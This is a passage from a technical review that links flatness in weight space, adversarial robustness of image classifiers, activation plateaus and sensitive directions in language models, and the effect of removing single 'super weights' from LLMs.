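The bound has no remainder and does not require the network to be at a minimum. Shifting all the rows changes neither $g_h$ nor $D$. Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance $\tau$ gives the certified radius for the activation:

$$\rho=\frac{2\tau}{\|g_h\|+\sqrt{\|g_h\|^2+D^2\tau/2}}$$

In the three-example network, $\|g_h\|$ is 0.231 and $D$ is 0.693. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the radius is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the false radius. The same formula can certify a prediction, because when the loss is below $\log 2$, the correct class has a probability above one half and is therefore the predicted class. Setting $\tau$ to keep the loss below this threshold gives a radius of 0.990 for a class-1 example, whose distance to the decision boundary is exactly 1.

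For small tolerances, the radius is close to $\tau/\|g_h\|$, so the slope for the single example limits it and the curvature hardly matters.

On the five ResNets, the bound held for all 71,680 perturbations that Opazo measured. It was typically 4 percent above the actual rise at a relative change of 0.00001, but 4.9 times too high at 0.001 and 38 times too high at 0.01. The bound assumes the greatest possible curvature everywhere, so it becomes looser as the perturbation grows.

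Turning this into a guarantee about inputs requires dividing $\rho$ by a proven Lipschitz constant for all the layers before the last. Opazo's bound does not provide one, and the ResNet tests perturbed only activations. Walter and colleagues note that constants valid for all inputs tend to be too large to be useful in modern networks, while those valid near one input are too hard to compute accurately. If the earlier layers could stretch distances 1,000-fold somewhere in the input space, a radius of 0.99 in the activation would become 0.00099 in the input, even if they never stretch distances that much near the image being tested.

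The refutation does not affect most of what Walter and colleagues measured. Their closed form for the last layer is exact, and their findings on attack paths, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, and the transfer of adversarial images do not depend on the theorem. They were also right that flatness does not rule out nearby adversarial examples, since scaling can make a network arbitrarily flat without removing any of them. But their certificate does not establish their other main claim, that low relative sharpness guarantees a safe radius around each example. They do not appear to have replied to Opazo's objection.

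## Image classifiers trained against one perturbation and tested on another

Flat networks might be more robust in practice, even though low curvature in the weights does not guarantee a safe radius around an input. Researchers can test this by training a classifier against one kind of perturbation and attacking it with the other. They ran most of these experiments on small image classifiers between 2020 and 2024, and the results appear to conflict.

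### Training with SAM, attacking the images

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers with SAM, which perturbs only the weights, and then attacked the images. Their main example is PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. The table gives its percent accuracy on clean test images and under AutoAttack, which could change each image by a Euclidean length of at most 32/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each color value by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 255.

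| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 per color value | 58.3 | 52.4 |

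Zhang and colleagues emphasize the rise from 3.4 to 25.4 percent, which compares SAM with the optimizer Adam. SGD is the fairer baseline because image researchers usually build SAM on top of it. SAM's gain over SGD is 14 points, which is still large for a method that never perturbs an image. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain, since AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. However, the gain required large weight perturbations, up to ten times the default of Foret and colleagues.

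Adversarial training reached more than 50 percent robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. That drop is larger than it needs to be, because Zhang and colleagues' main comparison uses networks trained against much larger changes than the test allows. Training against changes of Euclidean size up to 16/255 lost only about 2 points of clean accuracy relative to SGD and gave more than twice SAM's robust accuracy. SAM is therefore the better choice only for someone who can't give up any clean accuracy or doesn't have enough compute for adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, SAM takes about twice as much computation and ten-step adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much.

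SAM's gain in robust accuracy varied with the dataset and the network. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM raised robust accuracy from 2.5 to 10.3 percent, while adversarial training reached between 27.7 and 32.8 percent. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for PreActResNet-18 but only 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. SAM did not help against ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise. One SAM network scored 32.6 percent on corrupted images, and the SGD network scored 34.9 percent.

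All of these attacks are weak. The usual budgets for CIFAR images are 128/255 in Euclidean length or 8/255 per color value. Zhang and colleagues used 32/255 and 1/255 and reported no results at the usual budgets, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain under a stronger attack.

### A model with one robust feature

To explain the gain, Zhang and colleagues analyze a simplified classification problem in which the label $y$ is either $1$ or $-1$. One feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and it is robust because a small change cannot flip its sign. The other $n$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Each one predicts the label only weakly, but together they predict it well. An attacker who can shift all of them by more than $\eta$ can make them predict the wrong label.

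A linear classifier adds up the features with weights $w_1,\dots,w_{n+1}$ and predicts the sign of the sum. Its robustness depends on how much weight it gives to the robust feature relative to the others:

$$R=\frac{w_1}{w_2+\dots+w_{n+1}}$$

Ordinary training gives $R=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\,/\,(2n\eta)$. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon<\eta$ multiplies this by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$, because the attack reduces the useful part of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta-\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=\eta/2$, the classifier relies on the robust feature twice as heavily as it does after ordinary training.

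SAM also raises $R$, because accuracy falls more slowly when $w_1$ is too large than when it is too small. A classifier that has to tolerate errors in $w_1$ therefore does best with $w_1$ slightly above its ordinary optimum. Zhang and colleagues calculate that SAM multiplies $R$ by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$.

That formula is wrong because the proof drops a factor of $1/2n$ from an exponent. With the factor restored, SAM multiplies $R$ by about $1+\rho^2/3n$. For 100 weak features and a weight budget of 0.5, the increase is 0.08 percent instead of 17 percent. The proof also holds the other weights at 1 and perturbs only $w_1$. If all the weights could grow in proportion, the predictions would stay the same and a fixed weight budget would stop mattering. The model shows that SAM can push a classifier toward robust features, but the push is much too small to explain why robust accuracy more than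 doubles.

### Perturbing images and weights together

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which the network keeps getting more robust on training images late in training but becomes less robust on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on 84 percent of training images but only 43 percent of test images. The loss under attack also became more sensitive to changes in the weights as this gap grew.

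The paper's remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network against both perturbations at once. With $f_w(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$, and $w_l$ and $v_l$ for the weights of layer $l$ and the change to them, the objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

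The inner maximization finds the worst change to each image separately. The outer maximization finds a weight change that all the images share, limited in each layer to a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights. In practice, AWP runs ten PGD steps on the images, then takes one gradient step on the weights to raise the loss on the attacked images. It then updates the original weights as SAM does. The weight step adds about 8 percent to the training time.

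On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per color value, AWP raised PreActResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.44 to 54.73 percent at the end of training. The gain between the best checkpoints was smaller, from 52.79 to 55.39 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. Adding AWP to five versions of adversarial training on WideResNets raised the best checkpoints' accuracy under AutoAttack in every case, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

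The effect of a weight change depends heavily on its direction. A worst-case change with $\gamma=0.005$ flattened the loss about as much as a random change with $\gamma=1$, which is as large as the weights themselves. Random changes small enough not to disrupt training hardly improved robustness.

A flatter loss did not always make the network more robust, however. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images, because the network could no longer fit the attacked training images well.

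### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, asked whether flatness explains why some versions of adversarial training work better than others. They measured the flatness of the adversarial loss, meaning the loss after an attack on the images. For one example, their average-case measure is

$$\mathbb E_v\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)$$

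where $\mathbb E_v$ is an average over random weight changes and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any color value. The worst-case measure replaces the average with a maximum. The attack has to start afresh for every weight change, since image changes designed for the original weights would understate the loss at the new ones.

Both measures use layer-by-layer budgets like AWP's, so rescaling a layer doesn't affect them. Rescaling does affect the top Hessian eigenvalue. When Stutz and colleagues scaled up the weights of one trained network, this eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505, and when they scaled the weights down, it rose to 7,936. Neither change affected the network's robustness.

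In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Stutz and colleagues tested, average-case flatness correlated at 0.85 with adversarial loss on test images, and flatter networks tended to be more robust. The correlation for worst-case flatness was only 0.54. Stutz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the worst-case measure's sensitivity to how large a weight change is allowed, which made networks harder to compare. The average-case measure used random changes up to half the size of a layer's weights, while the worst-case measure limited changes to 0.075 percent of the size of those weights.

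The table shows some of the networks, with their error rates under AutoAttack in percent. Lower flatness values mean a flatter loss at the end of training.

| Training method | Error at the end | Error with early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With label smoothing | 61.2 | 54.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 56.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
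| With AWP | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With AutoAugment | 54.0 | 53.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With extra unlabeled images | 48.9 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP made the loss much flatter in both senses, even though it trains only against the worst case. AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image transformations and does not perturb the weights, made the loss even flatter in the worst case.

Much of the relationship seems to reflect robust overfitting. Early stopping shrinks AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training from 8.5 points to 1 point, which is about ten of the 1,000 test images. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, has the flattest average-case loss in the table but the highest error with early stopping. But overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole relationship, because Stutz and colleagues also tested published networks whose training had stopped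 early, and these were flatter and more robust than their own.

Confidence may account for another part. An overconfident network has a high loss whenever an attack succeeds, and its overconfidence can also make that loss change more when the weights move. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers, nearly halved the average-case measure but lowered the error by only 1.6 points.

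### Robustness that does not transfer

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a case in which robustness to weight changes and to image changes did not go together, although the results so far suggest that they tend to. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and attacked the images and all the weights together with 100 steps of PGD, varying the allowed size of each change separately. The network trained against image attacks was more fragile to weight changes than the ordinary network. A network trained against weight changes resisted image attacks only slightly better than the ordinary one.

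A workshop version of *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes each network's accuracy over all combinations of the two budgets in a single score, where higher means more robust. Ordinary training scored 12.18, training against weight changes scored 15.07, and adversarial training scored 20.37 despite its weakness to weight changes alone. Adding a penalty on weight sensitivity to adversarial training raised the score to 25.23.

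Tsai and colleagues derived the penalty from a bound that helps explain the failure to transfer. Suppose every input value can change by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and every weight in the second layer by up to $\varepsilon_2$. With $h_1$ for the first layer's activation and $d$ for its number of entries, no pre-activation in the second layer can move by more than

$$\varepsilon_2\|h_1\|_1+\varepsilon_x\|W_1\|_\infty\big(\|W_2\|_\infty+d\,\varepsilon_2\big)$$

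Here $\|h_1\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $h_1$, and $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest such sum over the rows of a matrix $W$. Large activations amplify the effect of weight changes, and large weights amplify the effect of image changes. Training on perturbed images penalizes the effect of $\varepsilon_x$ but does not directly penalize a large $h_1$. The product $d\,\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_x$ appears only when both perturbations occur, so testing each one alone would miss it.

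However, the experiment is weak evidence about how fragile adversarially trained networks are. It allows each weight to change by up to a fixed amount, regardless of how large the weights are. These networks have four layers, ReLU activations and no biases, so multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output scores by 10,000 and changes no prediction. The rescaled network can withstand weight changes ten times as large. The adversarially trained network may therefore have looked more fragile only because its weights were smaller. Tsai and colleagues also used different optimizer settings for it than for the ordinary network, which could have affected the size of the weights.

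### Comparing the losses and the budgets

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they perturbed different losses. SAM flattens the loss on clean images, while AWP flattens the loss on attacked ones. Stutz and colleagues measured both kinds of flatness in the same networks. Flatness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the adversarial loss, compared with 0.85 for flatness of the adversarial loss itself. The loss can be flat on clean images but steep on attacked images, which lie a short distance away in image space.

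This also fits the sizes of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues found gains against image changes so small that the attacked image stays very close to the clean one, where flatness of the clean loss could plausibly help. AWP's gains are at budgets four to eight times as large, but AWP trains on images attacked at those budgets. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 under the weak attack, SAM reached 51.8 percent robust accuracy, adversarial training reached 84.8 percent, and AWP with adversarial training reached 86.3 percent. Most of the robustness at that budget therefore comes from perturbing the images.

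The weight budgets also differ. SAM limits the length of the whole weight change, so most of the change goes to the layers with the largest gradients. AWP, like Stutz and colleagues, gives each layer a budget proportional to its weights, while Tsai and colleagues give every weight the same absolute budget. Rescaling can change a network's fragility under a fixed weight budget without changing its response to any image, so no amount of robustness to image changes can guarantee robustness under a fixed budget. A proportional budget removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that robustness will transfer.

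### Early-layer weight changes as hidden attacks

A weight change in an early layer alters the activations that every later layer receives, so it acts as an activation perturbation on those layers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, call this an implicit adversarial attack. If the loss stays low when the early weights change, the later layers must tolerate the resulting changes in their inputs. Training with noisy gradients tends to find flat regions, and Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary training therefore gives a network some robustness to perturbations of its hidden activations.

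The outer-product formula for the weight gradient shows how flatness can lead to such robustness. For one example, the squared norm of the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is $\|g\|^2\|h\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pre-activation. If a classifier's predicted probabilities match the data, the average of this squared norm over examples is about equal to the trace of the layer's Hessian block. A flatter loss therefore requires a smaller gradient $g$ or a smaller activation $h$. Layer normalization rescales activations to a standard size, which largely prevents $h$ from shrinking, so $g$ has to shrink. Switching off more ReLU neurons is one way to shrink the gradients passed back through the network. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why most neurons in the fully connected blocks of trained transformers are inactive for any given input.

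Changing early-layer weights can produce only some of the possible activation changes. Peng and colleagues point out that changing a weight used in many places has correlated effects across all of them, while an attacker who perturbs the activation directly can change each entry independently. They expect this limitation to be most severe in convolutional networks, where a small filter produces a large map of activations. It should be milder in transformers, which apply the same weights to every token, and mildest in plain fully connected networks.

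For example, a typical first layer for CIFAR images applies 64 filters, each with 27 weights, to a 32×32 color image. Each filter produces 1,024 pre-activations, one per position. Changing the filter's 27 weights can move those pre-activations in at most 27 independent directions, while perturbing them directly can move them in all 1,024. The image further restricts the effect of weight changes, since a filter responds in the same way to every identical patch.

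SAM and AWP also correlate the perturbations across images, because they apply one weight change to a whole batch. That shared change cannot push every image in its own worst direction, which plausibly explains why SAM improves robustness to attacks but does not match adversarial training. The SAM, AWP and joint-training experiments are only indirect evidence about hidden layers, because none of them attacked hidden activations.

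### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, convert between weight and input changes for a whole network instead of one layer. Let $J_\theta$ and $J_x$ be the matrices of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and the input. Yoo and Yoon match every weight change of length up to $\gamma$ with an input change that has the same effect on the output and a length of at most

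$$\gamma\ \max_x\ \frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_\theta)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values. They state this as an exact result, but it holds only to first order. In the two-weight network with both weights and the input equal to 1, the formula says that an input change of 0.141 can match any weight change of length 0.1. Raising both weights equally takes an input change of 0.146 to match.

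To first order, a network that keeps its loss low for all input changes within this radius also keeps it low for all weight changes up to $\gamma$. This holds even though all examples share one weight change, because each example can have its own matching input change. But the required radius grows as the output becomes less sensitive to the input (smaller $J_x$), and adversarial training tries to reduce that sensitivity. The same weight change then corresponds to a larger input change, which may exceed the budget used in training. An adversarially trained network can therefore remain fragile to weight changes, as Tsai and colleagues observed.

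Yoo and Yoon also argue that if the loss stays low under small changes to the weights, it stays low under small changes to any input. This argument requires a low loss on every example, but flatness ordinarily concerns only the average loss. With 50,000 training images, an average loss below 0.01 still allows a loss of almost 500 on a single image.

Their theory predicts that data augmentation leads to flatter minima when it produces many slightly altered copies of each image. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, produces many such copies on CIFAR-100, while two methods that change an image's style produce almost none. Augmentations that produce many close copies tended to improve robustness more consistently across corruptions, attacks and changes in the type of image. This is consistent with AutoAugment's effect on flatness in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues,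 though augmentation methods differ in much more than how close their copies are.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that SAM makes networks more robust to small image changes, but disputes the reason. Some attacks alter non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but are easy to disturb. Others exploit bugs, which are quirks of a particular trained network. The study measured the smallest image change that could induce the features of another class. SAM left this measure largely unchanged but reduced the weakness behind the bugs.

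This account contradicts Zhang and colleagues' explanation that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features. It also explains SAM's high clean accuracy, since the network can keep using fragile patterns that help on clean images. If this account is right, SAM's advantage should fade once the attack budget is large enough to alter those patterns.

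## Sensitive activation directions and critical weights in language models

Researchers perturb hidden activations directly to study what language models represent. In a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. They can change this vector at an early layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how much the output changes.

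### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2. Small changes had almost no effect downstream, but the effect grew quickly once the changes passed a certain size. They called the insensitive zone around an activation a plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the edges of plateaus by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. One pair of prompts begins "The house at the end of the street was" and ends in either "very" or "in". With $A$ and $B$ for the two activations after the first layer and $F$ for the rest of the network, they measured

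$$d(\alpha)=\big\|F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\|$$

as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. The output barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. Between prompts with similar meanings it moved at a nearly constant rate, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both prompts lie on the same plateau.

They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump, so training produces the plateaus. They saw similar results in four other model families, but not in Gemma.

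Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the plateaus to the fully connected blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding those blocks' outputs constant during the interpolation removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks changed little. Each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened their edges, so the response to the same perturbation looks more abrupt when measured in later layers.

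Plateaus make activation tests with few search steps hard to interpret. The gradient is small inside a plateau, and its size is little help in estimating how far away the edge is. A single gradient step may therefore miss a harmful direction that a longer search would find.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also ask whether plateaus are related to flat regions of the loss in weight space. Converting weight changes into activation changes gives a partial answer. A fully connected block's last weight matrix adds its output directly to the residual stream, so a change to that matrix does little harm if it is small enough to keep every token's activation on its own plateau. This argument applies only to that matrix and to changes this small.

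Choosing a fair random direction for comparison is difficult too. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported that moving toward another real activation affected the output more than moving in a random direction. They became less confident after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) introduced a better random baseline that appeared to account for much of the difference. The effect also depends on which activation is perturbed. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations, even those built to resemble real ones.

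### The angle at which a plateau breaks

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared six kinds of direction. They turned an activation $h$ through an angle $\alpha$ without changing its length:

$$h(\alpha)=\cos\alpha\;h+\sin\alpha\;\|h\|\,u$$

Here $u$ is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to $h$, scaled to length 1. A rotation of 20 degrees moves the activation by about 35 percent of its length. Every perturbation is proportional to $\|h\|$, so a long activation is not harder to disturb merely because it is long.

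Their main model was Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at layer 40, the second-to-last, moved from its original value. They took the median over 30 short prompts drawn from web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they recorded the largest movement that each direction produced alone and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two.

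They then rotated toward mixtures of the two directions. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sines of the breaking angles for the directions alone, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two components of a mixed rotation when it breaks the plateau. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\Big(\frac{x}{s_1}\Big)^p+\Big(\frac{y}{s_2}\Big)^p=1$$

If $p=2$, a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone, when distance along each direction is measured in units of that direction's breaking point. If $p>2$, it takes a larger distance for a mixture to break the plateau, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their combinations.

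| Kind of direction | How it is chosen | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Most active entries in a learned dictionary of directions | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions with the largest downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
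| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal component | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Drawn uniformly | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The random-difference control is the strictest, because it differs from a contrastive direction only in that its paired prompts share no concept. Contrastive directions also had mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when the rotation was at layer 5, 10 or 20. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

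The effect is consistent but small. An even mixture has to go $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far as a pure direction, which is 5 percent farther at $p=2.3$. If the model responded to each direction entirely separately, the mixture would have to go 41 percent farther.

The exponent is measured relative to each direction's own breaking point, so it also does not rank directions by how much damage they do. MELBO directions come closest to being the worst directions because an optimizer searched for them, but it maximized the change in later activations rather than the loss.

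### The error-correction hypothesis

A model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by assigning them nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. Each active feature then causes slight interference along the directions of others. In theory, a model that computes with these features has to suppress the interference while letting real features through, so it should be more sensitive along feature directions than along mixtures of them. $p$ should therefore be greater than 2 for feature directions and close to 2 for arbitrary directions.

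Second-order curvature could not produce this pattern for all features at once. A quadratic response has at most one eigenvector per activation dimension, so it cannot single out more directions than there are dimensions. The same limit applies to a Hessian computed at a hidden layer. If the hypothesis is right, the Hessian's top eigenvectors would miss many of the directions to which the model is especially sensitive.

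Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their method on a two-layer network whose features they knew. The true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The values in real models may therefore be low because the candidate directions are imperfect. But plateaus could also come from general robustness to noise, or from a mechanism that pulls unusual activations back toward typical ones. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with high exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

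A simpler possibility is that the downstream effects of the two mixed directions partly cancel. The sum of the directions would then break the plateau later and their difference would break it sooner, even if the response is purely quadratic. A cosine of only $-0.09$ between the two effects would delay an even mixture by the same 5 percent. The random controls would not reveal this, because their signs are arbitrary and such interactions average out. The mixtures only added directions, so measuring both the sum and the difference would settle the question.

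### Directions that depend on the input

A direction can be harmful for one prompt and irrelevant for another. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) ranks directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B using the singular values of an averaged Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the layer-12 activation. This finds directions that matter on average but can miss those that matter only for particular inputs.

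Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, show how large the difference can be. They reworded multiple-choice questions and collected cases where Qwen3-32B's answer changed from right to wrong. Moving the output of one attention layer back toward its value for the original wording repaired 16 of 37 failures. Shifts of matched size in directions taken from other questions with the same answer letter repaired 10 of 148, and shifts in random directions repaired none of 148.

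The harmful direction even depended on the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewordings that led to these failures, 28 caused an error under only one of four orders, and none under all four. Hu and colleagues started from known failures, so their result is about directions that undo damage. An earlier test of the same approach on all questions, including those the model still answered correctly, showed no clear benefit.

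*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) compared random, data-aligned and trajectory-aligned directions. The tokens of a text trace a path through activation space, and the researchers measured how sharply that path bends. At middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they perturbed each token's activation 300 times per kind of direction, each time by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation.

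When the perturbations lay along the token's recent path, bending the path more increased the model's uncertainty about the next word. Bending and uncertainty had no reliable relationship when the perturbations lay along random directions or the principal components of activations in general. King and colleagues measured whether bending and uncertainty changed together, not how much the output changed, so these results do not show that random perturbations were harmless.

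Random directions had little effect in another kind of test. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could report where in a text a vector had been added to their activations. They could often locate vectors that represented concepts, but with random vectors of the same size, accuracy was 0.84 percent for a Qwen model, 6.71 percent for a LLaMA model and zero for a Gemma model.

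Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, instead bound how much rewording a prompt can change the log probability of an answer. To first order, the change is at most the length of the gradient times the distance the activation moves. In Llama3.2-3B that distance grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the bound grew with it. But the change reaches the bound only if the activation moves exactly along the gradient. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a typical random movement has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so a large bound is weak evidence that ordinary rewordings change the log probability much.

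### Removing one weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began producing gibberish. They call such weights super weights. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and Phi-3-mini has six. Zeroing a super weight is a different test from perturbing the weights in a random direction or searching for the worst direction.

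All of the super weights are in the last matrix of a fully connected block, usually in an early layer. Let $m$ be the vector that this matrix $W$ multiplies. For one token, both the entry $m_k$ and the super weight $W_{jk}$ are unusually large. Their product dominates channel $j$ of the output and produces a huge value called the super activation. Skip connections then carry this value through the rest of the network at almost constant size.

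Other researchers had already described such values as massive activations. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they occur in a few fixed channels, typically at the first token or at punctuation, and attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75 percent and raised the probability of words and symbols that carry little meaning. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent, while the model without the super weight ranked "the" highest, at 9.0 percent.

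The table gives Llama-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14 | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, super activation restored | 50.09 | 721 |

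Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not make a weight critical. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection partly explains why, since rescaling changes a weight's size but not the product $W_{jk}m_k$ that removing the weight takes away.

### Restoring the activation without the weight

For the last row of the table, Yu and colleagues left the super weight at zero but restored the super activation at the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the super activation explains only part of the super weight's importance.

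The recovery may be smaller than that figure. The restoration undid only about 10 percent of the damage when measured by the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. On two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's scores equal the original model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five, the restored model regained 31 percent of the lost accuracy.

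The rest of the damage also passes through the activations. Setting $W_{jk}$ to zero subtracts $W_{jk}m_k$ from channel $j$ at every token and has no other direct effect, so restoring that channel at every token would repair the model completely. Yu and colleagues restored only the giant value, so the remaining damage must come from the smaller changes at other tokens.

The two kinds of fragility are the same if the activation perturbation covers every token that the weight affects. Perturbing only one token's activation, even the most conspicuous one's, would underestimate how much harm the weight change can do.

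Removing an activation channel at every position can also break a model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words, has one channel that is up to five times as large as the next largest at all positions. Without it, the model repeated the same words endlessly, whatever the prompt. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no such dominant channel, lowered accuracy only slightly on the same math problems.

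### Later work on super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found the same collapse in five models when they removed weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published or confirmed. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. In five other models, they picked weights by size, and removing these had no measurable effect. Size is a poor way to find super weights, so those models may still have them.

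Subramanian and colleagues also trained selected weights of the two OLMo models while freezing everything else. Training the 100 to 8,192 largest weights reduced accuracy on science questions to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. In OLMo-1B, training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.65 to 64.18 percent. Subramanian and colleagues call all the large weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B. The experiment therefore shows that training only the large weights harms the model, but it is weaker evidence about the few weights whose removal wrecks the model.

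Other weights can compensate for the loss of a super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes removing a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without relearning the missing weight. This is plausible because many different weight changes can produce the same activation.

Keeping the super weight is not enough to protect a model either. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) compressed weight matrices of Llama 2 7B by reducing their rank. Preserving the super weight required a rank of at least 1,500, but this alone did not restore the layer's activations. A layer with no super weight was just as sensitive to compression.

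### Weight changes that training amplifies

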